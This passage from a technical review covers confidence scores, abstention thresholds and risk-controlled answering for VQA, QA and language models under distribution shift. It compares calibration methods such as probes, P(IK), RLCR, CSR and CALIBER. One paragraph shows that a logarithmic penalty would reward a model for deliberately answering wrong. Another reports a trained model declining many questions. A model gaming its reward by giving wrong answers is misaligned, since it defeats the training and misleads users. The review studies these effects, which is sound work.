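| 33 | 5.3 | 12.0 | −28.7 | −3.5 |
| 50 | −6.1 | 0.1 | −30.0 | −11.1 |
| 67 | −17.6 | −10.5 | −43.2 | −16.0 |

A system that never answers scores 0. With a penalty of 100, the Selector did worse than never answering once a third of the questions came from AdVQA, and MaxProb did slightly worse with only a tenth. CLIP-ViL trained with Learning from Your Peers was the only method in Dancette and colleagues' results that stayed above 0 at a share of 33%, scoring 3.4, although they write that every method falls below 0 from that share.

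OFA-Large with a held-out Selector, the most accurate of the three models, had the worst Φ_100 on the equal mixture, at −26.6, compared with −11.1 for OFA-Base and −7.9 for CLIP-ViL. Yet it ranked its answers best, with the lowest AURC. A likely reason is that high ID accuracy lets a model use a threshold that admits many answers. With thresholds set for a 1% risk, OFA-Large answered 32% of ID questions and CLIP-ViL only 13%. Such a permissive threshold probably also admits more wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

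### Realised risk

Dancette and colleagues also measured how far the error rate departed from the target. They set thresholds for risks of 1%, 5% and 10% on the ID validation questions and applied them to new ones. For OFA-Base with the Selector, the risks on new ID questions were close to the targets, at 1.05%, 5.07% and 10.18%. When a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA, the risks rose to 1.43%, 6.19% and 12.23%. Across all 15 combinations of model and confidence score, the risk on this mixture was 0.95% to 1.83% for the 1% target and 5.75% to 6.56% for the 5% target.

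The overshoot of about one point comes from only a small share of unfamiliar questions. At the 5% threshold, OFA-Base answered 49.5% of the ID questions and 46.2% of the mixture, which implies, by the weighted-mean formula, that it answered about 16% of the AdVQA questions. The two risks then imply that roughly 37% of those answers were wrong. On an equal mixture, the same threshold would give a risk of about 13%, though this estimate is rough because AdVQA contributes so few of the answers. In Dancette and colleagues' plot for the 1% target, the realised risk also moves well away from the target as the OOD share grows. The Selectors trained with Learning from Your Peers stayed closer to the target than MaxProb did.

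Thresholds sometimes transfer better. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes language models that make their claims vaguer when they are unsure. Thresholds chosen on LongFact, a benchmark of long factual answers, kept the risk fairly close to its target on another such benchmark, FactScore, especially when the target was low. The out-of-distribution curve was still worse than the in-distribution one. These two benchmarks are probably more alike than VQA v2 and the adversarial AdVQA.

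### Guarantees and what they assume

A threshold that only just meets the target on validation data leaves no margin for sampling error, so risk-control methods add one. *COIN* (2025) states the aim for question answering as an error rate of at most α among the answers given, with probability at least 1 − δ. The usual procedure has three steps.

1. For a candidate threshold, count the n labelled calibration answers that reach it and the k of these that are wrong.
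2. Find the error rate U at which k or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound.
3. Accept the threshold if U is at most α.

If five of 100 answers are wrong and δ is 0.1, the observed error rate is 5% but U is 9.1%, so the threshold passes for a 10% target but fails for a 5% one. Lower targets need more data. Even with no errors, certifying a 10% risk takes 22 answers, and certifying a 1% risk takes 230.

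Trying many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, certifying a risk of 10% then takes 66 error-free answers instead of 22. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this increase by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from strict to permissive, and stopping at the first failure. A bad threshold can be chosen only if the first bad one passes, which happens with probability at most δ, so each test can use the full δ. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on everything.

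The margin can greatly reduce how many questions a system answers, even when the mixture stays the same. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) studied a language model that turns questions into database queries and gets 45% of them right, choosing thresholds on half the questions and testing them on the other half. For a target risk of 40%, an ordinary threshold let the system answer 58% of questions at a realised risk of 38%. The certified threshold let it answer only 16%, at a risk of 22%, and no threshold could be certified for the lower targets of 20% and 30%.

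All these guarantees depend on an assumption about the data. A theorem in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) requires the calibration examples to be independent draws from the deployment population. Other methods need only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and test questions together would not change their joint distribution. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kamath and colleagues' work on domain shift as motivation, but its guarantees rest on the same kind of assumption.

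A change in w violates both conditions, even if no new type of question appears. A developer could correctly certify a threshold for an equal mixture of SQuAD and TriviaQA questions. If TriviaQA's share then rose to 80%, the risk would rise according to the weighted-mean formula. More calibration data from the old mixture wouldn't help, because it would only make the risk estimate for that mixture more precise.

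### Certifying each group

The overall risk is a weighted mean of the risks among the ID and OOD answers, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. If both are at most α, the overall risk is at most α for every w. To keep the threshold valid for any mixture, the developer has to certify it on each group separately.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* applies this idea to multiple-choice questions. After a moderate change in the mix of groups, a single threshold broke the per-group error limit in up to 47% of trials. The paper's method groups questions by subject and by difficulty, which it estimates from the model's own behaviour. It certifies a threshold for each group and divides δ among the groups. A question that fails its own group's threshold can still pass the threshold of a broader group, which is calibrated on the questions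 left over. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the method either abstained on every question or left some excess risk.

In Kamath and colleagues' results, the calibrator was right on only 72% of the OOD questions it answered, even at the threshold for 90% accuracy overall. A threshold that guaranteed 80% accuracy on each part of the mixture would have to be stricter, and the system already answered fewer than half of the SQuAD questions at the 90% threshold. Separate thresholds would avoid answering even fewer SQuAD questions, but the system would need to know which part a question belongs to.

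Certifying a group also requires labelled questions from it. Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they report how often their thresholds failed. They studied small language models that choose from a list of options, for example to answer a science question or sort a customer's message. Their risk score is a logistic regression on measures such as the top probability and its margin over the second option. They fitted the regression and certified its threshold on ID data plus two other datasets, much as Kamath and colleagues used a third dataset. The target risk was 10%, and they tested each method 27 times on shifted data.

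| Method | Tests in which the risk exceeded 10% |
|---|---|
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 3–5 of 27 |
| MaxProb, certified threshold | 5–15 of 27 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 9–14 of 27 |

The ranges cover different models. If the guarantee applied, we would expect up to about three failures at δ = 0.1, so the learned score came close to its nominal reliability without any guarantee. MaxProb had the same certification procedure and data, which suggests that the choice of score matters at least as much as the statistical method for setting the threshold. The last method uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The system answered only when the set had a single member. Conformal prediction controls how often the set misses the right option over all questions, not the error rate among answered questions,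 so some of the method's failures could have occurred without any shift.

### Reweighting the calibration questions

If the calibration data contain every type of question but in the wrong proportions, a developer can reweight them. With group labels, the developer only needs to estimate each group's coverage and accuracy at the threshold and put the new w into the formula. Without group labels, the developer can use the importance weights described earlier to give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones.

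Large weights leave few effective examples. For weights r_i, a common estimate of the equivalent number of unweighted examples is

n_eff = (Σ r_i)² / Σ r_i²

Suppose 40 of 2,000 calibration questions are of an unfamiliar type that makes up 80% of new traffic. Reweighting the calibration set to match the new traffic gives each unfamiliar question a weight of 40 and each of the others about 0.2. The effective sample size is then about 62, which is too small to certify a low risk.

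*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from a batch of unlabelled new prompts by comparing their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the text) with those of the calibration prompts. A setting, λ, controls how strongly the method discounts the old data. Higher values give larger answer sets, while lower values may give sets that contain the right answer less often than the target rate if the shift is severe. A developer has no labels from the new domain to tune λ with.

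*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) deals with mixtures whose proportions are unknown. Its language experiment uses TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, with 819 calibration questions from each and test sets that mix the two in randomly varying proportions. The method compares each test question with the calibration questions and doesn't need a label saying which dataset the question came from. The experiment resembles the sweeps over w, except that the calibration data include both datasets. Only the proportions change at test time, which is the case that reweighting can handle.

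### Using questions without labels

A running service has plenty of unlabelled questions, and these can reveal a change in w. The simplest signal is the share of questions that reach the threshold. If the developer has measured c_ID and c_OOD, an observed coverage C gives

w = (c_ID − C) / (c_ID − c_OOD)

In the example with Kamath and colleagues' calibrator, a fall in coverage from 56% to 44% would indicate that the OOD share had risen from 0.5 to 0.8. MaxProb's coverage would fall only from 48% to 42% for the same change, so the calibrator gives a clearer signal. The estimate is valid only if the new questions behave like the OOD questions used to measure c_OOD. If the system is confident on the new questions, coverage hardly falls and the change goes unnoticed.

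Average Thresholded Confidence, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), estimates accuracy directly. It sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of labelled ID answers below it equals the error rate on that data. The share of new answers below the same cut-off is then the predicted error rate on the new data. For the SQuAD reader, 19% of SQuAD answers would fall below the cut-off. The prediction is accurate if the new data, like the ID data, has as many wrong answers above the cut-off as right answers below it. MaxProb's overconfidence on OOD questions would tend to put too many wrong answers above the cut-off, so the predicted error rate would probably be too low.

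*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) avoids a fixed cut-off by training a second model on many datasets to predict a language model's accuracy from the distribution of its confidences. On multiple-choice questions from unseen datasets, its estimates were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points with 200 unlabelled questions and 2.6 with 1,000, which is accurate enough to notice a serious drop. However, both methods predict accuracy over all questions, whereas the developer needs the accuracy of the answers above the threshold. Li and colleagues' few-shot recalibration predicts this, but it was tested only on familiar subjects.

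An alarm can also trigger a stricter threshold without any estimate of accuracy. Saeed and colleagues monitored the stream of decisions with several statistical tests, set to raise a false alarm on at most 5% of unchanged streams. One test compares how often the model chose each option in the last 50 decisions with how often it usually does. This test caught 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequencies that tests based on confidence or embeddings missed. After an alarm, the system switches to the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on in-distribution data and the other on the two extra datasets. However, using drift to select the threshold barely changed the number of failures. The test that worked best also needs a fixed list of options, which most question-answering systems don't have.

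Any estimate from unlabelled data needs an assumption about how the new questions relate to the old. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proves that one can recover the risk on a new population from labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs, even if people labelled only a selected part of the old data. The proof works by estimating the expected error for each kind of input and averaging it over the new inputs. The estimate will be wrong if the same kind of input is more error-prone in the new population, as OOD answers with a MaxProb of 0.6 were.

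Grading a random sample of the system's recent answers avoids this assumption. If five of 100 graded answers are wrong, the upper bound of 9.1% applies until the mixture changes, whatever datasets the questions resemble. The same grades can be used to estimate the effect of a higher threshold, because the system has already given every answer that would pass it. Checking whether a lower threshold would be safe requires grading answers that the system withheld.

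## Confidence transfer in large language models

A general-purpose language model can answer questions without training on a question-answering dataset. Its training text is huge, often undisclosed, and may include the test questions, so it is unclear which questions are out-of-distribution for the model. *Mixup Model Merge* (2025) makes this point about Llama-2-13B and suggests the term "out-of-example" for test data the model hasn't explicitly seen.

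Most recent studies of confidence define out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the data used to fit the confidence method. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), for example, the in-distribution data are the graded answers used to train a predictor of correctness. If a developer trains a model on HotpotQA to give better confidence scores, TriviaQA counts as OOD, even if the model's pretraining data included a lot of trivia.

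Out-of-distribution questions can be easier than in-distribution ones. In the tests in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 19% of HotpotQA questions and 67% of TriviaQA questions without passages. Adding TriviaQA questions to a HotpotQA test would therefore lower the error rate, and with it the lowest possible area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). If the AURC stayed the same, that would suggest the model's confidence was separating right answers from wrong ones less well.

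Other papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) in other senses. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) raises a question's "OOD level" by rewording it and adding stray characters. Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, tests whether a model's uncertainty can identify questions from another dataset. Kamath and colleagues' outlier detector has the same task, and it ranked answers worse than MaxProb did.

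### Four sources of confidence

The first source is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability is split among them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by labelling multiple-choice options with letters, so that each answer was a single token. Their largest models were then well calibrated on a wide range of questions.

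For free-form answers, the model judged whether its own proposed answer was true or false, and the probability it assigned to "true" was taken as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, this score, P(True), was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Twenty examples improved its calibration, and showing the model five of its own sampled answers before the true-or-false question improved its judgments on short-answer tasks.

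Answer probabilities are also less informative when a model writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning text usually determines the answer, so the answer tokens have high probabilities whether or not the reasoning was sound.

The second source is agreement among sampled answers. Semantic entropy measures it as follows:

1. Sample K answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, using another language model or a measure of word overlap to compare them.
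3. Take the share P_m of answers in each group m and compute the entropy, SE = −Σ P_m ln P_m.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* converts the semantic entropy (SE) of a model's sampled answers into a confidence of exp(−SE). If 12 of 16 answers agree, three others agree with each other and one differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.70 and the confidence is 0.50. The confidence would be 1 if all 16 agreed and 0.06 if no two did. The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

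Stated confidence, the third source, is a number that the model writes along with its answer. It takes only one response and works with models whose internal workings are hidden. But in the same paper's tests, a model trained to state its confidence gave different numbers for responses with the same meaning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidences cluster on a few values, even after training that penalises miscalibration. Many answers therefore share the same confidence, so an operator has few thresholds to choose from.

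The fourth source is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A linear probe takes a vector h of activations, often at the last token, and returns

q = σ(v · h + b)

where the weights v and the constant b come from training on answers marked right or wrong. A probe is therefore a kind of forecaster, with thousands of inputs instead of a few logits.

### Predicting success before answering

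Kadavath and colleagues were among the first to test whether a language model's learned confidence carries over to other tasks. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question, then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share of correct answers. This prediction, called P(IK) for "probability that I know", depends only on the question.

The table compares two versions of a 52-billion-parameter model. One was trained only on TriviaQA, and the other on the first four tasks in the table. In LAMBADA, the task is to predict the last word of a story passage. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25. AUROC is given as a percentage, and a random ranking scores 50%.

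| Test task | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, TriviaQA only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86.4 | 87.3 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8 | 98.7 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 60.6 | 85.3 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 68.7 | 88.1 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 62.4 | 75.2 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Ranking and calibration transferred differently. On arithmetic, the TriviaQA version ranked questions almost perfectly, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the other version. On LAMBADA, its confidence scores were uniformly low, so a threshold chosen on TriviaQA would have withheld many correct answers. The SQuAD reader, by contrast, was overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

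*Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference* (2026) reports similar caution in a later experiment. It used a P(IK) classifier, fitted on MMLU, to choose which questions a small model could handle. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the classifier passed only 21 of 448 questions to the 8-billion-parameter model, which answered 14 correctly. This avoided many errors, but the classifier is of little use at 5% coverage, and 21 answers are too few to estimate accuracy well.

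Training on four tasks instead of one improved P(IK) on GSM8K word problems, which neither version had trained on. This agrees with the finding that calibrators for reading-comprehension models benefit from examples from more than one dataset. But the added tasks included arithmetic, so GSM8K was closer to the four-task version's training data.

### Probes on new datasets

Probes do very well on the dataset used to fit them, but their results on other datasets range from nearly as good to worse than random. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the most extreme case. Probes fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 18% to 47% on HaluEval, a collection of made-up answers, which means they tended to rank wrong answers above correct ones. Probes fitted on HaluEval reached 99%, so the activations contained the necessary information. The two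 probes used unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.08.

Fitting a direction on three datasets at once raised AUROC on a fourth, the science question set SciQ, by 31 points for Qwen2-7B, 42 for Mistral-7B and 24 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The gains on a set of common-sense questions were nearly as large. A direction that works for several datasets is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one of them.

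Models also differ in how well their probes transfer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes probes fitted on each of three datasets and applied to the other two. Their accuracy was compared with a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome. Llama's probes beat this baseline by 18.9 points on their own datasets and by 15.2 points on the others. Gemma's and Qwen's probes fell below the baseline on average on the other datasets, although Gemma's did better than Qwen's on their own datasets. In *No Answer Needed*, probes transferred well between more pairs of datasets for Llama 3.3 70B than for any other model tested. This suggests that size may help, but only a few models were compared.

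Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input to a probe under the same conditions, using five models and seven datasets: three with short answers, two with yes-or-no questions and two with multiple choice. On the dataset used to fit the probe, simple inputs such as raw activations were hard to beat, and 128 to 256 graded answers were enough for good results.

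All the probes did worse on other datasets, especially those with a different answer format. The raw activations lost most of their advantage. More compact inputs, such as the ten highest token probabilities or a measure of how much the activations vary inside the network, held up better. Larger, non-linear probes generally did worse than linear ones on the new datasets. Srey and colleagues suggest that such probes learn patterns specific to the original dataset, and the BERT calibrator that Varshney and colleagues fitted on SQuAD probably failed for the same reason.

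Srey and colleagues also fitted probes on all seven datasets and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other subjects. The probes were about as good as methods that need no training, including some that require five samples per question. Results varied greatly by subject, and some were close to random.

Transfer is easier between similar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe predicts during the reasoning whether the model will reach the right answer, so that the model can stop early. The probe transferred well in both directions between GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench. It beat every baseline at every abstention rate, even with thresholds set on the original dataset. But both datasets consist of mathematics problems, so the result is little evidence of how well the probe would transfer to a different subject or answer format.

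A language model can also learn to predict from the text alone whether another model's answer is correct. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on several models' graded answers to MMLU questions. The trained model's predictions carried over better to models from other families than to the TriviaQA dataset. Knowing which questions are hard therefore seems to help predict correctness for many models, but only on familiar kinds of questions.

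### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model samples answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for poor confidence. Their method, RLCR, has the model write its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

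R = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

E[R] = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also has an incentive to give the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty lacks this property. A model could score 0 by giving a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would score 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. The model would score higher by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

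Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA (obscure facts), CommonsenseQA, GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the results in percent. The four middle rows are for a model trained only for correctness. The separate classifier is a second language model trained to judge that model's answers.

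| Confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six others | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 39.7 | 53 | 54 | 53.3 | 40 | 54 |
| Stated, correctness reward | 63.0 | 37 | 50 | 53.9 | 46 | 50 |
| Answer probability | 63.0 | 36 | 72 | 53.9 | 42 | 60 |
| Linear probe | 63.0 | 10 | 55 | 53.9 | 38 | 53 |
| Separate classifier | 63.0 | 7 | 66 | 53.9 | 24 | 58 |
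| Stated, RLCR | 62.1 | 3 | 69 | 56.2 | 21 | 68 |

For the model trained on correctness alone, expected calibration error (ECE) equals the error rate on both HotpotQA and the other datasets, as it would if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer.

RLCR ranked answers almost as well on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, but its ECE rose from 3% to 21%. The probe and the classifier also lost much of their calibration, and they were worse at ranking answers to begin with. Answer probabilities gave the best ranking on HotpotQA, but their AUROC was 12 points lower on the other datasets.

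RLCR transferred less well from mathematics. A model trained with it on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 67% on such problems and 60% on five other datasets, and its ECE rose from 10% to 25%. The separate classifier's AUROC fell from 78% to 55%. A version of RLCR that first trained on written examples of uncertainty analysis kept an AUROC of 66% on the other datasets, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for ordinary RLCR.

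The written analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to skip the analysis, its ECE on the other datasets rose from 21% to 26%. Adding the analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered that model's ECE from 46% to 39%.

### Rewarding agreement among correct answers

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* proposes a method, CSR, that improves the agreement signal instead of stated confidence. During training, the model samples eight answers to each question. If a fraction g of the other seven agree with an answer, the reward for that answer is

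R = c + λ [c g + (1 − c)(1 − g)]

A correct answer receives a larger reward when other answers agree with it, and a wrong answer receives a larger reward when they don't. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. Suppose three answers are correct, four share an error and one has a different error. With λ at 0.8, each correct answer receives 1.23, each answer with the shared error receives 0.46, and the answer with the different error receives 0.8. Training therefore discourages shared errors, which would otherwise look like confident answers.

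Late in training, when λ is 1.2, an isolated error receives a reward of 1.2, but the only correct answer of the eight receives 1. The reward therefore slightly favours scattered errors on questions that the model rarely gets right. This may partly explain why CSR was less accurate on HotpotQA than training for correctness alone (27.0% against 30.8% for Llama).

The researchers trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA, TriviaQA, MS MARCO (web search questions) and an open version of Natural Questions. The models were never given passages. The researchers compared CSR with RLCR and with Rewarding Doubt, which trains only the stated confidence. The table gives their results in percent, with the last three datasets averaged.

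| Model | Method | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | OOD accuracy | OOD ECE | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained, agreement | 29.5 | 70.5 | 49.2 | 13.2 | 76.2 |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 17.6 | 83.2 | 43.2 | 20.4 | 75.9 |
| | RLCR | 17.6 | 69.2 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 70.6 |
| | CSR | 9.8 | 91.3 | 48.4 | 11.1 | 80.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained, agreement | 30.5 | 84.1 | 36.4 | 24.4 | 77.0 |
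| | Rewarding Doubt | 16.1 | 82.4 | 36.1 | 10.9 | 73.8 |
| | RLCR | 23.7 | 75.3 | 40.5 | 18.7 | 68.6 |
| | CSR | 11.5 | 92.6 | 35.7 | 10.9 | 84.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Untrained, agreement | 25.6 | 77.5 | 49.1 | 18.2 | 73.3 |
| | Rewarding Doubt | 9.9 | 90.7 | 30.6 | 14.5 | 76.8 |
| | RLCR | 21.2 | 67.2 | 44.5 | 17.4 | 67.7 |
| | CSR | 9.7 | 87.1 | 49.2 | 14.1 | 78.3 |

CSR improved ECE and AUROC for every model, but by much less on the OOD datasets. Compared with the untrained models, it lowered ECE by an average of 18 points on HotpotQA and 7 points on the OOD datasets, and raised AUROC by 13 and 6 points, respectively. On the OOD datasets, Rewarding Doubt matched CSR's ECE for Qwen and nearly matched it for Mistral. CSR's weakest result was an ECE of 25.1% for Mistral on MS MARCO, compared with 18.8% for Rewarding Doubt.

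The comparison with the stated-confidence methods is somewhat uneven. CSR's score uses 16 samples, and a question counts as correct in its AUROC if at least half of them are right, while the other two methods judge a single answer. Rewarding Doubt also led Mistral to decline 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions, and each refusal counted as an error. RLCR did far worse here than in Damani and colleagues' test, where its ECE on HotpotQA was 3%. The models and the absence of passages may explain the gap, but it suggests that the original result depended on the setting.

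Agreement is a more robust signal than these differences suggest. CSR improved average AUROC with four other measures of agreement that were not used in its training. Llama's AURC, averaged over the four datasets, was 43.1% without training, 37.8% after training for correctness alone, and 36.4% after CSR. The gap between the two trained models is small because the correctness reward had also made the model more accurate. For Qwen, AURC fell from 50.1% to only 49.3% with correctness training, but to 44.5% with CSR.

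### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can estimate its chance of success before it starts to reason, as P(IK) does, or judge its answer after reaching it. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to do both. They trained the first confidence to match the share of sampled answers to the question that are correct, and the second to match whether the particular answer is correct. They used the second confidence for evaluation.

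Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters were trained on numerical mathematics problems (BigMathDigits) and tested on three other datasets. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are for CALIBER.

| Test set | Model size | Accuracy | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits | 7B | 78.0 | 9.2 | 2.8 | 75.3 | 80.6 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38.2 | 14.9 | 9.3 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
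| TriviaQA | 7B | 63.0 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 81.4 | 80.9 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5.0 | 54.6 | 29.6 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| BigMathDigits | 30B | 81.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 80.7 | 79.7 |
| GPQA | 30B | 58.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57.0 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 80.8 | 85.7 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 4.9 | 43.7 | 39.9 | 67.0 | 67.3 |

CALIBER's main benefit is better calibration. On GPQA, it reduced the smaller model's ECE from 41.9% before calibration training to 9.3%, but AUROC barely changed (58.4% before, 58.5% after). A simpler method, in which the model states its confidence only after the answer but the training target is still the share of correct samples, ranked answers better than CALIBER on GPQA and TriviaQA at both model sizes. The simpler method would therefore be the better choice for abstention on a single dataset. However, the GPQA results are uncertain because the test has only 198 questions.

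Calibration was still poor on SimpleQA, where the models answered about 5% of the questions correctly. A constant confidence of 5% would have had an ECE close to zero, but CALIBER's ECE was 29.6% for the smaller model and 39.9% for the larger one. Another method, whose target averages the two kinds, had a slightly lower ECE for the larger model, 37.4%, but its AUROC was only 59.9%.

Matching each confidence to its own target seems to help transfer. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, ECE was higher on all three unfamiliar datasets for both models. On BigMathDigits, however, the swapped version was slightly better calibrated for the smaller model, so a developer who had only mathematics problems to test on could have chosen the version that transferred worse.

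### Missing evidence and unanswerable questions

Many systems give a language model passages from a retriever, and a good confidence score should depend on whether those passages contain the answer. P(IK) does so without special training. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the score was 18%, and it rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Across many TriviaQA questions, relevant articles raised the average score, and short articles raised it more than long ones.

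A harder test uses passages that look relevant but lack a necessary fact. Damani and colleagues included such passages in RLCR's training. HotpotQA provides two relevant paragraphs for each question. They removed neither, one or both in equal shares of the examples, always leaving eight paragraphs, so the model had to learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. But they didn't repeat this test with passages from a new source in their six OOD datasets, so it is unclear whether the skill transfers to another retriever or collection.

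Probes can also detect unanswerable questions, but a probe fitted on questions that lack an answer for one reason may fail on questions that lack one for another. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), probes for six models had an average AUROC of 94% to 98% on the datasets used to fit them. Probes fitted on one of two sets of unanswerable mathematics problems had an AUROC of 77% to 97% on the other. Probes fitted on SelfAware, whose questions have no known answer, had an AUROC of only 46% to 57% on one of the mathematics sets.

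The researchers decided in advance that transfer would count as a failure if the average cross-dataset AUROC was 65% or lower, or at least 20 points below the within-dataset average. Four of the six models failed, and all six failed when the researchers chose the network layer without using labels from the new dataset. So a probe that detects one kind of unanswerable question almost perfectly may still miss another.

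Models can also abstain on their own by declining to answer. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark. Language models struggled to abstain when they should have on it, and training for reasoning often made them worse. Such results measure the model's own decisions at one fixed balance between answering and abstaining, so they don't show whether a threshold on its confidence would have done better.

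### Separate datasets and changing mixtures

All these transfer tests measure performance on one dataset at a time, and some then average the results. None varies the OOD share w, and nobody seems to have done so for a current general-purpose language model with a confidence method fitted on one dataset. Wieczorek and colleagues varied the share from 0 to 1, but for models trained on visual questions. The language-model experiment that varied the proportions of TriviaQA and GSM8K questions used calibration data from both datasets.

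Measuring AUROC separately on each dataset leaves out most of the comparisons between correct and wrong answers that matter in a mixture. If Finlay and colleagues' smaller model were tested on an equal mix of BigMathDigits and SimpleQA, about 94% of its correct answers would be to mathematics problems, and 81% of its wrong answers would be to SimpleQA questions. A correct and a wrong answer drawn at random would therefore come from different datasets 77% of the time.

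Calibration gives some indirect evidence about how a model ranks pairs of answers from different datasets. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE, so CALIBER's average confidence must be at least 75% on BigMathDigits and at most 35% on SimpleQA. It would therefore rank most pairs from these two datasets correctly. If the model trained only for correctness was overconfident throughout, its average confidence would be about 100% on BigMathDigits and 84% on SimpleQA, which leaves much less room to separate them. A reward for calibration may therefore help more on mixtures of datasets than the AUROC values suggest.

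This calculation uses two datasets with very different accuracy, and it can't replace an actual sweep. The extra errors would also remain, so going from mathematics problems alone to the equal mix would raise the AURC floor from 2.6% to 22.0%, whatever the source of confidence.
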